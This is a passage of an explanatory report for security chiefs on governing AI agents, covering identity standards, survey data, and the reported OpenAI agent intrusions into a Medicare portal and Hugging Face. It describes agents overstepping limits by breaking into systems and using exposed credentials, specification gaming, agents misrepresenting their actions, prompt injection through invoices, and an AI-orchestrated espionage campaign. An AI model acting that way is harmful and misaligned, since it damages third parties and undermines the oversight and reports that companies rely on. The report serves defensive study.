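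This identity covers the software, not the model's reasons for acting. An agent that has followed malicious instructions in an invoice can still prove that it is the payment agent. It would also pass the agencies' proposed test for whether an agent is running unmodified code, because prompt injection changes what the model reads without changing the code.

With **OAuth**, the clerk can authorise the agent to read contracts on her behalf without giving it her password, using a token that can specify what the agent may do and for how long. An extension to OAuth allows the token to identify both the clerk and the agent. The payment system can then allow only actions that both may take, and record both names in its log. This provides the signed record of the requester that was missing in the procurement scenario.

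But a company can still approve an OAuth token that lets the agent do everything the clerk can. An ordinary token also works for anyone who holds it, as Drift's customers discovered. Some newer tokens work only with a secret key that stays with the program, so a thief needs both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

ExecutiveGov lists SPIFFE, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SCIM among the standards that NIST is considering for agents. OpenID Connect confirms who has logged in, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across many systems. SCIM could help with the neglected last step by closing a retired agent's accounts in the mailbox, contract store and payment system together, if all three support it.

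NIST's project began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of co-author Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October, Booth and three co-authors published ten design principles in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

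Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Every agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The rules for what the agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to try. Stopping a confused deputy requires several of these principles together, including limited delegation and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement.

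NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practical guide. Until then, a CISO has to combine existing standards and cover the gaps with the company's own rules.

### Questions without an agreed answer

NIST asks in its concept paper whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task. With a lasting identity, the manufacturer could review a year of the payment agent's behaviour and know what to shut down when finance stops using it. A new identity for each task would make a stolen one less useful, but would create thousands of records that no manager could review. The company could combine the two by giving the agent a permanent name and a temporary credential for each task. It would still have to decide whether a sub-agent gets its own name, and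 how many times one agent may pass permissions to another.

CISOs also hear conflicting advice about where to control agents. In *Assurance Never Sleeps*, Abe describes conversations with Australian security leaders for the events company Corinium. Some vendors want to control agents through the user, others at a gateway that agents' requests pass through, and others by extending existing identity systems. Several CISOs had heard different views of the same problem within a few weeks, and many phoned colleagues at other companies to compare notes. Abe doesn't say how many conversations there were, so we can't tell how common the uncertainty is. But the conversations are consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance's closed meetings, where participants couldn't agree whether an agent is an asset or an extension of its creator. Naming an owner for an agent also doesn't settle who is liable for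 what it does.

The Australian CISOs were also unsure how to keep checking an agent after approving it. Security teams have usually approved a product after a single assessment, but an agent's tools, data and instructions keep changing. Abe found no agreement on what continuous checking should involve, who should be responsible for it or what it costs to do properly. At the manufacturer, someone might have to reassess the payment agent whenever finance adds a connector or the supplier replaces the model, and finance and IT could each reasonably expect the other to pay.

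## When does an agent cause harm without any attacker?

An agent can cause harm without an attacker when it misreads an instruction, takes a shortcut that meets the wording of its goal but not the intent, or acts outside its task. Many companies report incidents like these in surveys, but the surveys also count attacks and provide little information about severity. The two best-documented events of 2026 happened in an AI developer's internal work, not in ordinary company use.

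### Three ways to go wrong

An agent can cause harm by misreading an instruction. Suppose a finance manager tells the payment agent to "close Harlow's open invoices", meaning that it should pay them. In the payment system, closing an invoice marks it as finished without paying it, so the agent closes them all and Harlow gets no money. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this kind of misunderstanding a common risk when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined. A clerk who deals with Harlow every month would probably have asked what the manager meant.

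An agent can cause harm by meeting its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, which the agencies call specification gaming. In their example, mentioned earlier, an agent maximises a server's uptime. It can change the update settings because its job is to look after the server. Security updates often require a restart, which counts as downtime, so turning updates off improves the uptime figure. The server then keeps every flaw those updates would have fixed, but the uptime figure won't show this unless someone exploits one.

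The uptime report would look good to a manager, so the problem could last for months. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules and tests that cover security requirements as well as performance goals. But an agent forbidden to disable updates could still find other shortcuts, such as postponing them every night. It would be safer to change the goal so that planned restarts don't count as downtime and every security update has a deadline.

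**A step outside the task.** The payment agent needs a missing order number. A configuration mistake lets its mailbox login open the purchasing department's mail too, so it searches there. It has permission to read those emails, but nobody meant to grant it. In a worse version, it finds a buyer's password in an email and logs in to the purchasing system with it, which exceeds its permissions as well as its task. Tighter permissions would have prevented both the search and the discovery of the password.

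### Is an agent like a human insider?

Security teams disagree about whether to treat agents as insiders. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 78% of 600 CISOs surveyed for the security vendor Trellix included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reports that only 19% of respondents in a study for DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, classified agents as equivalent to human insiders. The two questions differ, because a company can watch for harm by agents in its insider-risk programme without equating them with employees.

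| | Finance clerk | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Valid login for her work | Valid login or token for its task |
| How to detect harm | Look for activity that is unusual for her role | Look for activity that is unusual for its task |
| Motive | Money or a grudge, or none if she is careless | No personal motive; harm can come from pursuing the goal |
| Speed | Perhaps a few payments an hour | Possibly hundreds an hour |
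| Copies | One person | Many copies may share the same fault |
| Deterrence | Dismissal or prosecution | Nothing to lose |

The first two rows best support using one programme for both people and agents. SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a column by the chief executive of an insider-risk vendor, reports that Phil Venables, a former CISO of Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, maintains that agents don't need a separate programme. Whether a person or an agent is using an account, the security team has to find out what the account is doing and whether that matters. This makes sense for monitoring, since in both cases the team can't learn this from a valid login.

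The comparison with employees works less well for predicting harm. Security teams can, for example, watch an employee more closely after a resignation. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026), 93% of security leaders at organisations with a material data loss told Proofpoint that departing employees had played a role. Agents don't resign, so the nearest warning sign is a change to an agent's model, tools or instructions, and the security team may not hear about that.

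Deterrence doesn't work on agents. The threat of dismissal may make a clerk follow a rule, but in an agent's instructions it is only more text to process. The company therefore has to block a harmful action or be able to reverse it.

An agent's speed makes late detection more harmful. Trellix's respondents estimated that they needed about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. An agent that made one wrong payment a minute would make 900 in those 15 hours. Even 15 hours may be optimistic, because DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) gives an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, though responding to an incident and containing it may not be the same thing in the two studies.

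A company may use the same model and instructions in several offices, so one badly worded goal can affect the agents in all of them, whereas a careless clerk in one office doesn't make the clerks in another careless. But the company can test a copy of an agent on thousands of invoices before using it, which it can't do with a clerk. Agents may also be simpler to monitor. In Trellix's survey, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, and an agent has no privacy of its own, although its logs may contain personal data about staff and suppliers.

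### What the surveys count

In Trellix's survey, 95% of respondents linked at least one insider incident in the previous 12 months to "an AI agent or other autonomous system". Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* reports that in August and September 2026, an independent agency commissioned by Trellix questioned CISOs or other senior security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Some respondents may have counted ordinary automation as an "other autonomous system", and a link doesn't mean that the agent caused the incident.

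The survey's other main result suggests that agents are less dominant. Among the 587 companies that had an insider incident, AI or autonomous systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average. Careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43%, and deliberate abuse by these groups for 29%.

The 95% and the 28% are compatible. If a company had ten insider incidents in a year, and each had a 28% chance of involving an AI system, the chance that at least one did would be about 96%. So the 95% may mainly reflect the large number of insider incidents at large companies. The 28% is better evidence of how much agents contribute, although it is an average of companies' own shares, so a company with two incidents counts as much as one with 200.

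Neither figure measures severity, as Pogorelec points out about the 95%. A wrongly shared calendar could count as much as a leaked customer database. Proofpoint found that organisations that had suffered a material loss of sensitive data most often blamed malicious or criminal insiders, and that AI misuse or misconfiguration was among the other causes cited. Careless people may therefore cause more incidents overall, while malicious people cause more of the serious ones, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

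Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, asked more directly about agents exceeding their limits. It surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security for applications and agents. The leaders' organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Mascellino (2026) reported the results on 1 September in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

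TechInformed gives the definition behind the 65%, which is that an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access". The phrase covers both versions of the payment agent's search for an order number, although the second is much more serious. The 65% also combines two outcomes:

- 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation, for which EMA's examples included data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences;
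- 36% reported a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm.

About 59 respondents therefore reported actual harm. EMA didn't break the harm down by type or severity, so the 29% could include anything from an afternoon of repairs to a major loss.

The 65% could also be too low. Just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, but some may have missed one, since 47% of the whole sample had no automated, central inventory of their agents. Seven organisations most often learned of out-of-scope actions from a customer or other outsider. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, and 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

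None of these results separates accidents from attacks. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in an invoice also acts outside its intended scope, and a company could count the result as an insider incident. The surveys make it likely that agents at large companies often act outside their scope, but they can't show how often this happens without an attacker.

### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

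In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later explained in an email that the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

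OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute's, appeared entirely normal. The timeline published later contradicts him about the Institute, because it describes an attempt to get non-public data.

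Disclosure took much longer than the break-in:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the event after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
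| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| 24 September | Australia makes the event public |

The government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The event is a clear case of an agent stepping outside its task with no attacker involved. Someone asked the agent for research, the portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent treated the block as an obstacle to get around. But it had no valid login, so it was an intruder from the Australian side, and only OpenAI could have treated it as an insider.

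A company's own agent could put the company in OpenAI's position. If Harlow has an online customer portal that blocks access to an order number, the manufacturer doesn't want its payment agent to look for a flaw in the portal and break in, because the manufacturer would have to explain the intrusion to Harlow.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. Its account, quoted in Scientific American, described many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company didn't yet know which model was responsible. Hugging Face's own AI had played an important part in detecting and investigating the breach.

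The following week, OpenAI identified its own system as the source and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", Newsday reported. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, in a statement quoted in Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. This is OpenAI's own explanation, but it fits specification gaming, because breaking into another company to get through a test defeats the test's purpose.

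eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on 30 July that the agent had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI began a wider review of agent activity partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, and that review brought the Medicare event to light.

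### From the laboratory to the finance department

A CISO can't use either event to estimate how often a company's agent will break into something. Unlike the manufacturer's agent, the agents at Hugging Face were given a hacking task and, as Pogorelec notes, had reduced safeguards. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so even a very rare failure could appear in it, and the published accounts don't give a failure rate.

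The Medicare event is closer to ordinary use, because a company might give an agent the job of looking up public spending. But OpenAI says the event arose during an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The public models that companies buy have safeguards that this agent lacked, though it is unknown how much those safeguards would have reduced the risk. In a comment on the Hugging Face breach published by Scimex, an expert warns that a system may behave very differently if someone changes its tools, access, time or safeguards. A company's agent therefore may not behave like OpenAI's, and an agent that passed its tests may not stay safe after the finance team adds a connector.

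The deleted production database at Replit, one of OWASP's examples, is a more useful warning for most companies. The agent was doing coding work for a company and destroyed data without needing to break in anywhere.

### Who has to answer for the damage?

A company has to find out what an agent did before it can hold anyone responsible. In Palo Alto Networks' *State of Cloud Security Report 2026*, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, as had 46% of those in the financial sector, Help Net Security reported in November. The vendor surveyed 2,800 cloud security executives and practitioners in ten countries, according to DQ Channels' *Palo Alto Networks report highlights sensitive data exposure as top AI risk*. The figure doesn't show how often they failed or how much the missing information mattered. Reconstruction may be difficult partly because 53% of engineers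 log agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens.

EMA found that a similar share of organisations, 46%, couldn't easily produce a complete record of a given agent's last 30 days. Even a 30-day record can be too short, since OpenAI documented the Medicare event 54 days after it happened and could do so only because records of the agent's run still existed.

A company can't fill the gaps by running the agent again. The agencies say an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, because models choose their output partly at random and the surrounding information changes. If the payment agent closed Harlow's invoices in March, it might handle them correctly when an investigator repeats the instruction in April. The company therefore needs to have kept the original instruction, the documents the agent read, each tool call and the result. These logs can be very large and repetitive,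 and may not show what a tool did outside the monitored system. The agencies also warn that agents can misrepresent their actions, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for logs.

Even a complete record may not settle who is liable. If Harlow charges a late fee on the invoices the agent closed, the manufacturer presumably owes it, since Harlow's contract is with the manufacturer. The manufacturer's contract with the agent's supplier determines whether it can recover the fee from them. The agencies advise companies to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. Such policies help a company decide which executive is responsible for the loss, but they can't settle a claim by Harlow.

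Criminal liability is harder still, because offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended. After the Medicare event, Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", while Marles said the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any law. A taskforce was to advise on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide from the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, considers how criminal and privacy law may apply to such cases.

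CISOs worry that they will bear some of this liability. In Trellix's survey, 69% were concerned about their own liability, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown during the year, and 74% said their board didn't clearly understand the risk. The answers concern insider incidents in general, most of which involve people, so they don't show that 69% fear liability for agents, or that courts or regulators are holding CISOs personally liable.

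The concern is still reasonable, because a CISO may have to answer for an agent that another department chose and configured. Proofpoint found that 79% of CISOs were expected to manage AI risks without a matching increase in resources or expertise. At the manufacturer, the CISO could ask the finance director to sign a statement listing what the payment agent may do and which losses the company accepts. The statement wouldn't prevent a lawsuit, but it would show who made the decision.

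## How do attackers who use agents change the CISO's task?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, but criminals and spies also use agents to break into companies on purpose. These agents mostly use known techniques, but they work faster, cost less and attack more targets at once. The CISO therefore has less time to fix flaws and stop intrusions, and must protect systems that attackers used to ignore.

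### Which steps agents speed up

Koch calls this speeding-up of intrusions "attack compression". CISA similarly wrote in November 2026 that agentic attack tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

| Step | What agents do faster | What changes for the manufacturer |
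|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Search websites, job adverts, public code and forgotten online services | Its old supplier portal gets as much attention as its main website |
| Finding flaws | Examine software and settings for weaknesses | Its home-made software is no longer safe just because it is rare |
| Writing exploits | Turn a published flaw into a working attack | It has less time to install the fix |
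| Deceiving staff | Write personal, fluent messages and vary them | Clumsy wording no longer gives a fraud away |
| Exploiting access | Test stolen logins and sort stolen files | A thief may use a stolen token before anyone reads the alert |

The first row may matter most to a mid-sized company. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to study an ordinary manufacturer closely.

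ARTEX, an attack tool released in July 2026, connects a language model to penetration-testing software, which companies use to find their own weak points through authorised attacks. In a notice of 13 November, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI reported that criminals and others had misused the tool since at least August. The FBI considers it particularly good at exploiting partner portals, legacy services and other neglected systems. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

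Faster detection alone won't solve this. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour. At the manufacturer, someone might have to cut off the payment system on the day suppliers are due to be paid. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. Software could act sooner, but Rik Ferguson of the security vendor Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action can disrupt a critical service as much as the attack would.

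Defenders have one advantage for now, because these tools favour speed over stealth. Ireland's cyber agency expects them to interact with decoy systems, which no employee has a reason to visit. A decoy supplier portal could therefore give the manufacturer an early warning, provided that someone monitors it around the clock.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, the company detected attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

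Human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate separately. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, tested stolen logins and sorted stolen data. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human review took two to ten minutes.

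Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

The account has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the story.
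- It doesn't explain how it calculated the 80–90%. A few minutes of human judgement about where to attack may matter more than hours of scanning.
- It treats rates of several operations per second as proof of autonomy, but ordinary scanning software is also that fast. Anthropic's access to the group's exchanges with Claude is better evidence.
- It gives no comparison with the group's earlier attacks, so a handful of successes among 30 targets can't show that AI made the group more effective.

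Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that defenders should use AI. But admitting that spies misused its product was embarrassing, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the report. The case is good evidence that a capable group handed much of an attack to an agent, but weak evidence of how much the group gained from it.

### What the UK's tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, can compare models under the same conditions, which Anthropic couldn't do with a real campaign. In one kind of test, models must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

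AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how quickly the best models improve on this measure. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which means it nearly triples in a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

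These estimates are uncertain, particularly for the newest models. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of that model's abilities. But the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

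AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, to keep results comparable over time. The results therefore understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

The other kind of test uses a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. The table combines results from AISI, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

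| Range | Published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
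| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take human experts about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access.

Zero Energy addresses part of that objection. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, gave it stronger controls and planted no route for the models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems. They had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

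Even so, the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave them an easier way in than AISI had intended. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, who might have noticed something in 15 hours. Unlike most companies' networks, it also had no cloud services.

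Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a good security team.

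Developers' safeguards may not keep such abilities from attackers for long, because attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Haigh cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The gap varies by test, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts it at about seven months on The Last Ones. The article reports that a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per run, so the cheaper model may still cost an attacker more per successful attack.

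### Why the bottleneck moves to patching

After finding a possible flaw, a company still has to check that it is real, decide how urgent it is, and prepare, test and install a fix. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the rest of this work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

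In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* that the most underrated AI threat was that organisations would learn how vulnerable they are and lack the capacity to respond. Participants in the Cloud Security Alliance's closed meetings in 2026 reported that this was already happening. They considered triage, governance and repair the main constraint, and described vendor contracts and change procedures designed for a slower pace.

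The San Francisco meeting produced a simple measure, the "absorption rate", which is the number of findings resolved divided by the number created. Suppose the manufacturer gets 500 new findings a month and resolves 300:

300 ÷ 500 = 0.6

If a company receives 500 new findings a month and repairs 300, its repair rate is 0.6 and its backlog grows by 200 a month, or 2,400 a year. If a better scanner then doubles the new findings to 1,000 and the company doubles its repairs to 600, the rate is still 0.6, but the backlog grows by 400 a month. A CISO should therefore report the backlog along with the rate.

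Checking findings before they reach the engineers can help as much as hiring more engineers. If the security team first removes 150 false alarms from the original 500 findings, 350 remain. Resolving 300 of those gives a rate of 0.86, and the backlog grows by only 50 a month. Several organisations at the meetings send engineers a finding only after confirming that an attacker could exploit it.

The absorption rate counts every finding equally, so a team can improve it by closing easy ones while leaving a dangerous one open. Standard severity scores only partly fix this, because they don't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw or combine it with others. Koch cites Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux. Nobody can exploit it from outside, but an attacker who already has a minor account on an unpatched machine can use it to take full control.

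Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. That is hard for manufacturers, because an untested update could stop a production line, and for any company without round-the-clock staff. Reducing the number of systems to repair may be easier. Roth recommends keeping a plugin, permanent login or supplier connection only if there is a good reason for it. Closing an old supplier portal, for example, removes all its flaws, including those nobody has found yet.

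### Faster attackers and the company's own agents

Companies are adding new targets for attackers while they try to remove old ones. If the manufacturer's coding agents write software that adds 100 findings a month, its absorption rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5, even if the attackers and the repair team stay the same. Each new agent also has credentials and connections that someone has to protect.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents at work in October and November 2026. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole keys to AI models and used them to run the agents that searched for more keys. Even a criminal with no interest in the manufacturer's payments therefore has a reason to steal the key that connects the payment agent to its model.

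Attackers' speed makes the permission problems described earlier more urgent. The security vendor Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, MeriTalk reports. A monthly review of permissions can't stop an attacker who can steal the payment agent's token and use it within minutes. The FBI has made machine identities one of six themes in a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

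### What defenders gain from the same tools

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search for flaws, and they have legitimate access to their own code and settings. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer with access to the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW sells security testing, so it benefits from interest in such tools.

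AISI tried this on a test copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to find and fix a number of real problems, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In two larger government pilots, AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. That total excludes any flaws that were found but not fixed, so it doesn't show what share of the flaws found were fixed.

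A company may not need the newest model for this work. Participants in the Cloud Security Alliance meetings thought that older and open-weight models could find flaws at an expert level with a good harness. That helps both smaller companies and smaller criminal groups. The alliance's chief analyst thinks AI favours attackers for now and will probably favour defenders eventually.

### Telling an AI-assisted attack from an ordinary one

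Reports of AI-driven attacks are often hard to confirm, and the figures can become inflated as they are repeated. In October 2026, attackers using ARTEX compromised a backup service sold by the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers compromised, about 7% of the total.

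Accounts of a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda differ even more. Both cite the security firm CrowdStrike, but one reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while the other reports that it attacked over 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

Defenders can rarely tell from their own logs whether an attacker used AI. A burst of activity shows automation, but attackers were automating their work long before language models. Stronger evidence would be an intruder who meets an unfamiliar, custom-built system and tries a new, well-adapted approach within seconds, or does so on many different systems at once. Repeated attempts with invented logins would fit the errors that Anthropic described, though a careless person with an old password list could leave similar traces. Defenders could also test for AI by putting an instruction on a decoy page that a person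 would ignore and a language model might follow.

Better evidence comes from the attacker's side. An AI provider can match the times of a customer's requests to those in a victim's logs, and investigators can examine a captured ARTEX console or the records that Amazon's decoys collected. But the provider may see only a series of innocent-looking tasks, as in the 2025 campaign, and if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the provider has no records. Investigators who find no sign of AI therefore can't conclude that the attacker worked without it.

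Showing that AI made the difference is harder still, because investigators would need to compare the time, staff and success rate of similar attacks with and without AI. During an incident the CISO can leave the question open, because the company has to revoke a stolen token either way. The answer matters more afterwards, if the CISO asks the board for money to counter AI attacks and the intruder turns out to have used an old password on the supplier portal.

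## How well are companies controlling their agents, and what does control cost?

Many companies give agents authority before they can reliably trace or stop what the agents do. Tighter control takes staff time, slows the work and makes agents less useful. Human approval, the most familiar control, gives poor protection when people have to approve hundreds of routine actions.

### What Cisco's 29% measures

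The best-known comparison of companies' plans for AI agents with their readiness comes from Cisco, the network equipment company. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks in State of AI Security 2026* reports that 83% of enterprises planned to deploy agentic AI in 2025 and 29% felt prepared to do so securely. Cisco dates both figures to the start of 2025 and says the 29% felt "truly ready", but its announcement doesn't give the full questions or the sample size.

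The figures may come from Cisco's *AI Readiness Index*, published in October 2025. It also reports that 83% of companies plan to deploy agents, in this case within the next year, and that 29% are "fully equipped to detect or prevent AI-specific threats". If this is the source of the 29%, that figure covers all AI, not only agents, and a company with a few well-restricted agents could still have answered no.

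When asked directly about agents, 31% of the index's respondents said they were fully equipped to control and secure them. The respondents were 8,000 senior IT and business leaders responsible for AI strategy, not CISOs (Cisco, 2025). If everyone answered both questions, at least 52% planned to deploy agents but were not yet fully equipped to secure them (83% planning to deploy minus 31% fully equipped). Some of them may have become fully equipped before deployment, since the survey compared plans for the next year with current defences.

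Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a later survey by the security vendor Illumio of what companies had already done. Of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 70% let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Three in four had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported an agent starting an action that nobody had approved.

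Answers about visibility depend on how strict the question is. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In a survey of more than 1,600 leaders by the data-security vendor Rubrik, 23% claimed "full visibility" into their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. The 49% figure is the most useful for a CISO because investigators need to see individual actions.

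### Why companies put off restricting agents

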